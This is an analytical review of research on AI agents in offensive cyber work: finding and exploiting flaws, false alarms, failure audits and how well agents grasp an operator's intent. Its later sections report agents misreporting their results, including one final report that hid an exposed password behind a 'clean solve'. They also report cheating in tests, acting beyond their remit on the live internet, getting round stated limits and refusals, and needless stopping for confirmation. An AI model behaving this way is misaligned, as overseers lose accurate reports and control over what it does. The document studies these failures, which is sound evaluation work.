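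The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because it depends on what happens when very large numbers overflow. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole problem, though Kimi K2 came close. Fort also used a short program that appears to have a flaw but doesn't. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still saw a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, he added a test of that as well. The models' rankings changed from one task to the next:

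| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Analysis of the OpenBSD flaw (Fort's grade) | Recognised the harmless program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 runs |

Many larger and more expensive models, including several from Anthropic and OpenAI, failed on the harmless program. Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work in general, which supports AISLE's emphasis on the system around the model. This conclusion suits AISLE's business, but Fort published the prompts and answers so others could check them.

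The results show that recognising a straightforward flaw in a short piece of code no longer requires a leading model. But Fort selected the function for the models, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the right place in a large program. For the OpenBSD flaw, he also hinted at the kind of behaviour to consider. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argues that a well-designed harness narrows the search in much the same way before the model assesses the code.

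The security company Semgrep tested conditions closer to Anthropic's. It ran several models in Claude Code, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave them tools, and directed them to the files that contained the two flaws. None found either flaw. Most attempts failed even when Semgrep named the function. AISLE later reported that its own system had rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw, the simpler of the two, with cheap models. A good harness can evidently make up for a weaker model on some flaws, but no one has shown this for the OpenBSD flaw.

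Detecting a flaw also doesn't show that a model can exploit it. Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible answers about which defences were missing and what general approach might work. When he described an obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none of them found its solution, though several suggested others. Nobody tested these ideas. Fort thinks the boundary probably lies between reasoning about an exploit and independently inventing a way past such an obstacle, and he expects access to tools to narrow the gap. The ExploitBench results suggest that a wide gap remains even with tools. Apart from Mythos Preview, the only system on the leaderboard to run its own code did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, in its developer's own harness.

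### Why false alarms matter

Most of a large program is sound, so even a fairly careful model can bury the real flaws in mistaken reports. Let $\pi$ be the share of functions that contain a flaw, $s$ the share of flawed functions that the model reports, and $f$ the share of sound functions that it reports by mistake. The share of its reports that are correct is then

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

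Suppose one function in a thousand has a flaw and the model catches every one. If it also wrongly reports 5% of the sound functions, someone has to check about fifty reports to find each real flaw. Fort's models did far worse than that 5% error rate on the repaired FreeBSD code, where six of them gave the wrong answer in 12 of 18 runs. That code is an unusually hard case because it differs from the flawed version only by the repair, but the experiment shows that a model can easily find every flaw if it reports too much.

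Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity estimate in 89% of 198 reports. As Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, this doesn't show how often the model raises a false alarm before any filtering. Anthropic's harness uses another copy of the model to screen each report before people see it. Two outside users, Cloudflare and curl's maintainers, noticed that false alarms were rare, which is some reassurance.

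Epoch AI suggests that this reliability comes partly from Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits. A model that can turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit has confirmed that the flaw is real. With a weaker model, the harness or a human expert has to do the checking. The disagreement between Anthropic and AISLE is therefore partly about how the work is divided between the model and the system around it, with a stronger model doing more of the work itself. In XBOW's tests, which fit this reading, Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws.

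### What else changes with a new model

The comparisons show that the choice of model affects results, but not that better reasoning is the cause. A new model may also know more, have had more training in using tools, and keep trying for longer when an approach fails.

OpenAI's descriptions show that many things change at once between models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in software tests, which OpenAI thinks may reflect better instruction following and training to make the model more persistent. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as better at using computers, better at exercising judgement when instructions are unclear, and less likely to lose sight of the original request. Any of these changes could raise a score on CyScenarioBench even if the model reasoned no better than before.

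Comparing models of the same generation removes some of these differences. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least capable. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks, Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The three versions presumably share much of their training, so recent training methods can't be the only factor. But a more capable version may be better at both reasoning and following through, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

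Some findings do suggest that reasoning limits performance. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol search widely used, well-defended software for days at a time, pursuing many lines of investigation in parallel. The model found promising flaws but never completed an exploit chain. OpenAI identified the main bottleneck as "exploit development judgement", which includes deciding which leads deserve serious effort and ruling out those that can't lead to an attack. The model was persistent and had plenty of ideas to try. However, this is OpenAI's interpretation of the runs, and its definition of the bottleneck also includes turning crashes into controlled steps of an exploit, which takes execution as well as reasoning.

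GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the tasks in SRE-Bench in one attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 68.7% within four. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. With an equal chance on every task, it should have solved about 96% within four, so it must have failed on largely the same tasks each time. This suggests missing knowledge or weak reasoning more than careless slips, although a model that always gives up at the same point would produce the same pattern. The tasks also involve much less interaction with a live system than a real attack does.

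### Cyber scores and general ability

OpenAI's launch results allow a rough check of whether cyber scores rise in step with general ability, as the reasoning hypothesis predicts. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many general tests into one number, and OpenAI published it alongside ExploitGym scores for five models:

| Model | General index | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 30.4% |
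| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 28.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 30.3% |

The general index hardly predicts the cyber score. GPT-6 Astra is almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the index but solves far more of ExploitGym. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the index but only matches GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. Five models with similar index scores are too few for a firm conclusion, and the testing conditions also differed. For example, OpenAI lifted the benchmark's six-hour time limit for its own two models, and the Fable scores on ExploitGym come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

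The answer also depends on the choice of general test. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose only from 94.6% to 96.0%, with little room to go higher. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%, which removed most of the remaining errors. The largest rise, from 7.8% to 99.9%, was on ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The mathematics result favours the reasoning hypothesis. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 would be expected under either hypothesis, because the test demands both reasoning and action.

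### Changing the reasoning within one model

A cleaner experiment would keep the model the same and change only how much it reasons. Many recent models have an effort setting for adjusting this, but it can also change the actions they take. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that on τ²-bench, a test of agents that use tools, higher effort led models to write more reasoning between roughly the same number of actions. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair software, higher effort also led to longer runs with more actions. An attacking agent works more like a software-repair agent, so a better score at high effort could come from deeper reasoning or from taking more actions.

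More reasoning can also make results worse. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high helped five models and made no significant difference to four. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in loops of reasoning until it ran out of steps. Models that reasoned more per round tended to do worse than the others, even though extra effort helped half of the models, so comparing models with one another would have been misleading. Anyone who compares different cyber models and attributes the result to their reasoning risks the same mistake.

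None of these tasks involved hacking. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment on Cybench in which the share of tasks solved rose steadily with the spending limit. Most of the extra money went on reasoning and running commands. But the leading models ran at high effort throughout, and the budget covered reasoning and commands together. OpenAI's curves for GPT-5.6 on ExploitGym also combine the two, because they plot success against the total amount of text the model produces.

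None of these studies settles whether newer models are better attackers because they reason better. A more decisive experiment would vary the effort setting on cyber tasks while holding the number of actions fixed, then fix the effort and vary the number of actions. ExploitBench already limits turns, so it could be used for the first half. Higher success from more reasoning alone would strongly support the reasoning hypothesis. If success rose only when the agent could take more actions, the model's difficulty would lie more in testing its ideas and recovering from mistakes.

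## Do failed attempts show missing knowledge or faulty execution?

A solve rate counts all failures the same way. Suppose two agents attack the same website and neither gets in. The first never opens the page that contains the flaw. The second opens it, describes the flaw correctly and writes down a method that would work, but sends every request to the wrong address. Both score zero, but better knowledge could have helped only the first agent. The record of an attempt shows the difference because it contains every command and response from the target and, for some models, the reasoning in between.

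Machine-learning researchers call a failure like the wrong address a "knowing-doing gap". *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured this gap on a simple problem in which a model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, identified the best option in 89% of its written rationales but did not reliably choose it.

### ProjectDiscovery's audit

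In an audit he presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2026, Koyalwar looked for the same gap in hacking. He started with 60 target websites from the Argus benchmark and discarded six that were broken. The agents saw the other 54 only from outside, without source code or hints, and the prompt amounted to "go ahead and hack this website". The open-weight models were Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. The closed models were Anthropic's, up to Claude Opus 4.8. Between them, the open-weight models solved 52 of the targets and the closed models solved 48. He considers that difference too small to interpret, since changes to his harness changed the results by more.

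He then read the logs of 54 failed attempts by hand (there were also 54 targets, by coincidence). In one attempt, the agent failed to find the flaw. In 46, it attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. He doesn't break down the other seven in his written account.

He describes several kinds of slips. One agent named the right flaw and the right technique three times in forty turns but did something else each time. Another worked out the entire attack but failed because it left one character in the wrong form. A third read the correct machine name in a configuration file, then sent 24 requests in a row to a different machine. The agents rarely searched a site methodically. They usually guessed the type of flaw from how a page looked or behaved, and were usually right, which suggests they had learned a good deal about common web flaws from their training text.

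The audit's counts show that these agents seldom failed because they hadn't found the flaw. That only partly supports Underhill's (2026) summary of the audit, in *BSides 2026*, as evidence that AI knows more than it can execute. An agent can attack the right flaw without knowing how to get past a particular defence, or while reasoning badly about why its last attempt failed. Koyalwar gives examples of agents that had a complete and correct method, but doesn't say how many of the 46 did.

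Finding the flaw may also have been unusually easy on these targets. Liu and colleagues found that locating the flawed page was a major bottleneck in AgentCyberRange, and Koyalwar acknowledges that solve rates on CyberGym fall to 3.5% when agents get the source code without a description of the flaw.

A failed attempt can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but the run didn't draw it out. The second possibility is called the elicitation gap, and because of it, a solve rate is only a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Koyalwar's audit used two instruments to estimate how the failures divide between these explanations, and the estimates differed about fivefold, the difference between 10% and 50% of failures. The audit therefore leaves open whether the agents could have finished these attacks with another sample or a few more turns.

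The results have other limits. Mythos and Fable are missing because their safeguards blocked the work, even after he went through a verification process for security researchers. He also left out the leading models from other closed suppliers because he considered those models weaker. Apparently, only he classified the failures. He works for a security company, and a finding that models need help turning knowledge into action benefits firms that build the software around those models.

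The proportions may also depend on which failures he included. He read every failure in what he calls the admissible set, but that set can't include every failed run. Kimi K3 missed nine targets, and two models from another family solved 32 and 26, so if all three attempted the full 54, they failed 59 times in total. His written account doesn't give the rule for admitting a failure.

### Successes that were something else

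Half of all solves did not follow the route the benchmark's designers had intended. Some agents found a different exploit. Others came across an exposed password, or took the flag from the testing software instead of the target. In six challenges, agents got the flag without any exploit, in one case by making an ordinary purchase. In one run, the intended attack was working by the sixth turn, but on the eleventh the agent found a password and used that instead. Its final report described a clean solve and didn't mention the password.

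Solves by unintended routes don't all distort a score in the same way. A real attacker would use an exposed password, so a solve that relies on one shows a useful ability, though not the one the challenge was meant to test. A flag taken from the testing software shows nothing about the agent's ability to attack the target. The solve rate is therefore a poor measure of skill at exploiting the intended flaws, and it may or may not overstate how dangerous the agent is. Unintended routes also bias the sample of failures. An agent that is stuck on the intended attack but finds a password counts as successful, so a reviewer who looks only at failed attempts misses its earlier mistakes.

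Agents' own reports can't replace this reading. In *From Assistant to Agent* (November 2026), Yu and colleagues checked 360 runs by three penetration-testing systems. The systems reported 132 successes, but only 69 produced the required evidence by a valid route.

### Telling the agent what it missed

In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (June 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues intervened during the attempt instead of reading the record afterwards. (They are not the team behind *From Assistant to Agent*.) They tested an agent on 70 web targets with published flaws. The agent first had to name the exact catalogue number of the target's flaw. If it couldn't, the researchers supplied the number and let it try to exploit the flaw. An ordinary test would have recorded only a failure, without showing whether the agent could exploit the flaw once it was identified.

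They ran two agents on all 70 targets and five agents on a subset of 50, with and without a knowledge base of verified example exploits. All five agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the test on 50 targets:

| | Agent identified the flaw | Agent exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Without the knowledge base | 48–58% | 48–66% |
| With the knowledge base | 84–90% | 62–90% |

The study's main conclusion is that agents can exploit up to 90% of flaws but identify only about half. However, the exploitation figure comes from tests with the knowledge base, and the identification figure comes from tests without it. Under equal conditions, agents are not clearly worse at identification than at exploitation, and with the knowledge base they are generally better at identification.

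The researchers also report 51 cases in which an agent without the knowledge base failed to identify the flaw but exploited it once told what it was. If all 51 come from the 50-target test, as the context implies, the published totals can be used to divide the test's 250 attempts into four groups. Agents identified and exploited the flaw in 91 attempts, identified it but couldn't exploit it in 43, exploited it only after being told in 51, and failed at both tasks in 65. An end-to-end test would have counted the last three groups as failures, 159 in total. In 116 of these (73%), the agent had not identified the flaw.

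Koyalwar found one such failure in 54. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring rule. By his standard, an agent has found the flaw if it spots a weak page and attacks it correctly. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* also requires the agent to give the flaw's catalogue number to pass the identification stage. Giving the number depends heavily on recalling published flaws in particular products, which would explain why the knowledge base raised identification by 28 to 40 percentage points.

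This is the clearest evidence that missing knowledge holds some agents back, though it is less clear what kind of knowledge they lack. The knowledge base raised exploitation success by 8 to 24 points, but an example exploit supplies a method as well as facts, so the agent doesn't have to work one out. Even with the same model and knowledge base, the five agents' success at exploitation ranged from 62% to 90%. That range must come from the software around the model, chance, or both.

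The two stages are also less separate than the design assumes. Agents exploited 68% of the flaws they had identified themselves, but only 44% of those they had to be told about. Perhaps the flaws that were harder to identify were also harder to exploit, or perhaps agents that identify a flaw themselves learn things about the target that they can't get from a catalogue number.

### Acting on things that aren't so

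A website can often be attacked in a few steps. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026) studied longer attacks in a simulated company network. Canada's National Research Council ran the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The agent starts with control of one machine and has to reach a protected file elsewhere, then clean up. One scenario has nine steps and a harder one has ten. A second copy of the model judges whether each step succeeded.

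Each model worked in three ways. It followed an expert's plan, made its own plan from background information about the network, or worked from little more than the objective. The results for the nine-step scenario were:

| Model | Expert's plan | Own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
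| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | Not reported |

These are the best of several runs, so typical results were worse. The totals differ because agents without the expert's plan drew up their own lists of tasks. An agent can also reach the objective without completing every task. Opus 4.5 missed one of its 20 tasks, obtaining the administrator's password, but read the protected file by another route.

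In the logs, agents repeatedly failed in two ways. They lost track of the situation, redoing steps without using what they had already obtained, and they acted on assumptions that the evidence didn't support. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens looking for a privileged password without finding one. The judge marked the tasks as failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, tried an old password on a new machine, and got no further.

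Here the agent acted on a wrong idea, which is almost the reverse of the typical slip in Koyalwar's audit, where the agent had the right idea but didn't act on it. Both look like poor follow-through in a summary of results, but more careful execution won't help an agent that wrongly believes it has a valid password.

Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often carrying out and verifying the steps rather than forming a plan. Their harder scenario supports this, since no model completed more than six of its ten steps even with the expert's plan. In their easier scenario, some models seem to have been limited more by planning. GPT-5.1 completed every step when it had the plan but only two of ten tasks when it worked alone, so the lack of a good plan must have hindered it greatly. But the expert's plan also described how to recognise success at each step, which may have helped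 as much as the rest of the plan. Some failures reflect neither missing knowledge nor faulty execution, such as when DeepSeek's hosting provider repeatedly rejected its requests.

Task length may reconcile some of these results. Deng and colleagues sorted their 200 failed runs and found that better tools and documentation eliminated 68% of the failures on tasks of one to three steps. On a network that needed chains of five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted despite those improvements. Agents on short tasks mostly had the right approach but issued faulty commands, while on long tasks they forgot what they had found or stuck to a poor route. An audit of single websites would therefore find many faulty commands, and a study of whole networks would find many failures of memory and planning.

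### One slip, four labels

In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu and colleagues classified failures more carefully than anyone else discussed here. Two researchers independently labelled each of the 291 failed runs with every cause that applied, from a list of nine, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. The most common cause, present in 80.8% of failures, was that the agent recognised the flaw in general terms but couldn't build a working procedure for exploiting it. In 66.7%, the agent repeated something that had already failed. In 56.4%, it relied on missing programs or files.

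The leading cause sounds like what Koyalwar calls the gap between knowing and doing, but Yu and colleagues put it under "Knowledge & Grounding". The two researchers also had trouble applying this label consistently. In a trial on 60 runs, their agreement on it was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the second-lowest score of the nine causes. The study used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, so the proportions may not hold for current models, but the causes would still be difficult to label.

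Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents on long tasks in general, treats a wrongly formatted parameter as an error of planning. Much the same slip therefore has four names:

| Source | What the agent did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Koyalwar | Left one character of a correct attack in the wrong form | Gap between knowing and doing |
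| Deng and colleagues | Chose the right approach but issued a malformed command | Capability gap |
| Yu and colleagues | Recognised the flaw but sent malformed input | Knowledge and grounding |
| *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* | Used the wrong format for a step | Planning error |

All four are execution failures if the plan was correct. But execution also includes noticing and repairing errors, which makes the boundary less clear. For example, an agent that notices a failed login has to infer that the password is wrong. If that inference counts as reasoning, many failures to recover are not execution failures.

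Depending on this choice, the share of failures attributed to execution in Deng and colleagues' 200 records ranges from about a quarter to two-thirds. Missing tools and faulty syntax account for 26%. Adding the runs in which agents forgot earlier findings or lost information between stages raises the share to 56%, and adding those in which agents kept collecting information without using it raises it to 68%.

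The wider literature on agents has the same dispute. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines execution as carrying out the steps of a plan, and argues that researchers have mistaken execution failures for reasoning failures. By that definition, Sonnet's failure to verify the password was an execution failure only if its plan included a check; otherwise, the plan itself was faulty. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes failures on long tasks to poor planning instead. Even in simple environments with no uncertainty, agents that reasoned one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, while agents that compared the consequences of whole sequences of actions did much better. A run that ends in confused repetition may therefore have failed because of a bad decision near the start.

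### Supplying one ingredient at a time

Changing an agent's resources and checking whether it then succeeds is a better way to diagnose a failure than debating what to call it. If more reasoning fixes a failure to act, "execution failure" is at best an incomplete description. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared whether models knew that a task required an outside tool with whether they used one. For the ordinary version of one Qwen model, cases of knowing a tool was needed but not using it exceeded cases of using one without knowing it was needed by 42.6 percentage points. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the difference was 2.0 points. The two versions also differ in their training, and deciding to use a tool is much simpler than conducting an attack. Still, the result suggests that a gap between knowing and acting doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is already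 good enough.

Lovelace and colleagues gave their agents a record of what they had already explored, to keep them from losing track. It didn't improve outcomes, because their newer system had not been forgetting anything on these fairly short targets. One stalled run of the older system shows a failure of reasoning rather than missing information. The agent found a file whose name was the password, but tried the file's contents instead.

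Researchers can look for an elicitation gap by retrying failed runs with more resources or encouragement. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai et al., 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, which involve working out what a program does without its source code. On the harder puzzles, successful and unsuccessful runs got through the early stages about equally often, but 76% of successful runs recognised the program's central method, compared with 46% of unsuccessful ones. The researchers then retried some failures with a larger budget, more rounds of planning or an instruction to keep going. Only 10% to 15% of these retries succeeded, and some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without these changes. *Reveree* concludes that the models had reached the limit of their competence, although the larger budget was only $5 instead of $3.

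So understanding is the main obstacle in at least one part of offensive work, the part that involves the least interaction with a live target. Koyalwar's websites required far more interaction and far less analysis of unfamiliar code, which may be why the failures on them look so different.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents on restocking an inventory for 26 weeks, suggests a stricter comparison. It measures each agent against a reference strategy that has essentially the same information. If the reference knew more, the gap between them would combine losses from missing information with losses from failing to act. In hacking, evaluators could give an expert the agent's own record, cut off just before the failure. If the expert can see what to do next, the agent had enough information. Evaluators could also stop the agent at that point, ask what it believes about the target, and compare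 the answer with its next action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) made a similar comparison in small grid worlds and found that some failures came from how agents used information they already had. However, its measurements could not identify the cause of each failure, even though the researchers controlled every fact about those worlds.

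## Can models work from a vague goal and grasp what was meant?

An agent can reason well and act competently, yet pursue something the operator didn't want. Suppose a company hires a security tester and says only "see whether you can get into our systems". The tester has to decide what counts as getting in, how much proof the company needs and when to stop. There may be hundreds of possible weak points, so the tester also has to choose the ones that matter to this client. The tester should also understand, without being told, not to crash the payroll system to demonstrate a weakness or break into a supplier that never agreed to the test.

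Understanding intent combines three abilities: filling in an underspecified task, choosing from many leads those that serve the goal, and respecting limits that the operator meant but didn't state. A model can be good at one and poor at another. A criminal wants an agent that needs little direction and chooses its leads well, but may not mind if it ignores unstated limits. A legitimate tester may be unable to use an agent that ignores them.

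### Filling in the task

Current models can start from very short instructions. Koyalwar's agents solved most of their target websites from a prompt that amounted to one sentence. Ziegler quotes an XBOW tester who found that Mythos Preview came closer to working from "just go and find something" than anything the tester had seen before. This is the tester's impression, and XBOW doesn't report how success changed with the detail of the instructions.

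Some older models misjudged how much independence they had. In the first tests on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in open-source software, OpenAI's o4-mini solved only about 2.5% of the tasks. *CyberGym* (2025) attributes this partly to the model's caution. o4-mini often asked the user to confirm a step and then stopped, although it was supposed to work alone. None of the other ten models did this. The low score is therefore weak evidence of o4-mini's skill at triggering flaws, and a clearer instruction to carry on might have raised the score.

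An operator may also specify a method but care mostly about the result. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained the hidden string in 36 cases but used the assigned flaw in only 15 of them. Opus 4.7 obtained it in 9 and used the assigned flaw in 7. The benchmark's main score counts only the cases that used the assigned flaw, which makes sense for a test of exploit building, but an attacker who wanted access would count the others too.

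### Choosing among leads

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular tested what happens when the operator stops naming the target. They built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real security problem, and had a professional tester solve them all first. They then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Irregular's harness. When given one named site at a time, all three models solved the same nine challenges. Including failed attempts, each success cost less than $1 on six of the challenges and between $1 and $10 on the other three.

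In the broader version, the agents received the domain that hosted all the challenges and had to look for flaws anywhere on it. They often found several flags in a run, but they no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped from site to site, tried superficial checks and left promising leads unexplored, whereas the human tester concentrated on a site once it looked interesting.

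Wiz Research and Irregular don't say how many challenges the agents solved in the broader version, so the rise in cost is clearer than the fall in success. They also describe the results as a snapshot of mid to late 2025, and later models may choose better. But the test was easier than a real search. All ten sites had a flaw, so even an agent that picked one at random had something to find. The agents could also use the flags to confirm exactly when they had succeeded. Wiz Research and Irregular found that without such a signal, agents reported more false positives and exaggerated the importance of minor findings.

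Guidance can also narrow a search too much. While investigating a real security incident, Wiz gave an agent three web directories found in an initial search. The agent worked on them for about an hour, taking about 500 actions, and found nothing. A human investigator then searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. The human had an advantage, having watched the agent fail and learned where not to look. Still, the agent misread the operator's purpose by treating a partial list of leads as the limits of the search.

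In the broader challenge, the agents' scattered search looks more like poor planning than a failure to understand intent. They knew that they had to collect flags, and they could have done so by working through the sites one at a time. Choosing a lead always involves judging both what the operator values and what is likely to work, and this experiment mostly tested the second.

### What a description of the flaw is worth

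CyberGym compares precise and open-ended tasks on a larger scale. In its main version, the model gets a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, that covers roughly where the flaw lies and what causes it. In 2025, GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9% of the tasks with this description and 3.5% without it, using the same harness.

The 3.5% figure understates how often the agent could find a flaw of some kind. An input counts as a success only if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The agent gets no credit for finding a different flaw that the repair didn't fix, even though the instructions allowed it to look for any flaw.

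Scores with a description have since climbed close to the benchmark's ceiling, but the security company depthfirst, in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, complains that developers still mostly publish results only for that version. The nearest current equivalent to the 3.5% comes from CyberGym-E2E, the extension by Shi and colleagues, in which agents receive only the code and the means to build the program:

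| Share of 920 tasks | Triggered a crash | Repaired it without breaking the program's tests | Repair also fixed the original flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, $10 limit | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

By this stricter measure, the best agents found and fixed the benchmark's intended flaw on about a quarter of the tasks. The figure isn't directly comparable with 3.5%, because the tasks differ and the agent also has to write a repair. The repair makes little difference, though, since GPT-5.4 lost only two percentage points between triggering a crash and fixing it. It scored only 22.2% mainly because it usually found a different flaw. Shi and colleagues treat those findings as valid, and suggest that developers who want a higher match rate could tell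 the agent to find as many flaws as possible. Liu and colleagues also saw agents report genuine web application flaws that weren't on the benchmark's list.

On some tests, agents now rarely need a description of the flaw they are meant to exploit. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports that its agents, which run on open-weight models, succeeded on 97.5% of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of published vulnerabilities. The agents were not told what the flaw was. The reported figure for GPT-5.6, tested on 34 of the tasks, is 93.1%.

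Task descriptions can be misleading. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 (22.4%). In 110 tasks, the description and the patch both pointed to a different flaw from the one that caused the benchmark's reference crash. An agent that followed the description exactly could pass such a task without triggering the reference flaw.

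A description of a flaw gives information about the target but almost none about what the operator wants. Someone looking for an unknown flaw can't describe it, however clearly they write. The gap between CyberGym's two versions therefore mainly measures how hard it is to discover a particular flaw. By contrast, an operator who wants to attack one website can easily name it.

### The letter and the spirit of a rule

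XBOW tested the third ability, respecting unstated limits, more directly. Its agents attack clients' live websites, so before a script runs, something has to judge whether it could harm the site. XBOW collected a large set of scripts close to the line between safe and unsafe, labelled them by hand, and asked several models to judge them:

| Model | Agreement with XBOW's labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1% |
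| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% |

Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, but XBOW had tuned the prompts for it, so Ziegler considers Opus 4.6 the fairer comparison for Mythos Preview. When XBOW read Mythos Preview's reasoning, it often found that the reasoning had some merit. Some scripts complied with the wording of a rule but went against its purpose. Opus 4.6 tended to judge these scripts by the rule's purpose, while Mythos Preview tended to judge them by its wording.

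The same literalism made Mythos Preview too strict when judging whether reported vulnerabilities were real. It rejected false reports better than many earlier models, but it also rejected some genuine ones because the evidence didn't formally meet the criteria. Ziegler concludes that the model needs precise prompts and explicit statements of what counts as a threat.

This suggests that a model can be technically stronger without being better at grasping intent, because Mythos Preview was clearly the better of the two at finding flaws on XBOW's live sites. The evidence is thin, however, partly because Ziegler doesn't give the number of scripts. With 500 scripts, two equally good models could easily differ by 3.4 percentage points by chance, but with 2,000 they probably wouldn't. The correct answers are also XBOW's own judgements about borderline cases.

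With prompts written to suit it, Haiku 4.5 matched XBOW's intentions better than two much stronger models. Some of that lead is artificial if XBOW tuned the prompts on the same scripts it used for the test. Still, the result suggests that an operator can make up for a model's poor grasp of intent by writing better instructions.

### Misreading a limit or disregarding it

An agent that misjudges unstated limits may do more than the operator wanted. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August 2026 that agents had acted beyond their remit on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. AISI found no evidence that this caused real harm.

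The agents may have misread what AISI wanted, or understood it and carried on regardless. AISI hadn't told them to avoid such actions, and a mistake in some prompts made the task look impossible by permitted means. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI could not tell how well the agents understood that their actions were real.

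OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation in which AISI tested whether stating a limit would stop the model from overstepping it. When the instructions didn't mention whether the agent could use the internet, it acted out of scope in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, a drop of about 97%.

A written rule stops an agent that hadn't realised the operator would object as well as one that had realised but thought an unwritten objection didn't count, so we can't conclude that 97% of the overreach came from misunderstanding. The model's reasoning suggests that, in at least some runs, it knew the operator might object. In a subset of runs chosen because overreach was more likely, GPT-6 Astra considered the scope of its task every time and often overstepped it anyway. It frequently tried to ask for permission, which suggests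 that it saw the matter as doubtful, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. But it also often suspected that the environment was simulated. If it overstepped only because it thought nothing was real, these runs are weaker evidence of how it would treat an operator's wishes elsewhere.

OpenAI's own tests varied how the agent learned of a limit. The table shows how often each model tried to get round it, at the highest reasoning effort:

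| How the agent could know of the limit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A second model had just refused the action | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error appeared during office work | 64% | 19% |
| Nobody stated it, but the shortcut lay outside the assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |

The tasks differ, so the rows can't be compared on a single scale. But the lack of a stated limit can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 64%, because the model had seen the barrier and looked for another way to finish the job. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding work both to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes it may do anything not clearly forbidden. On this explanation, models both disregard instructions and misread them, and both probably happen.

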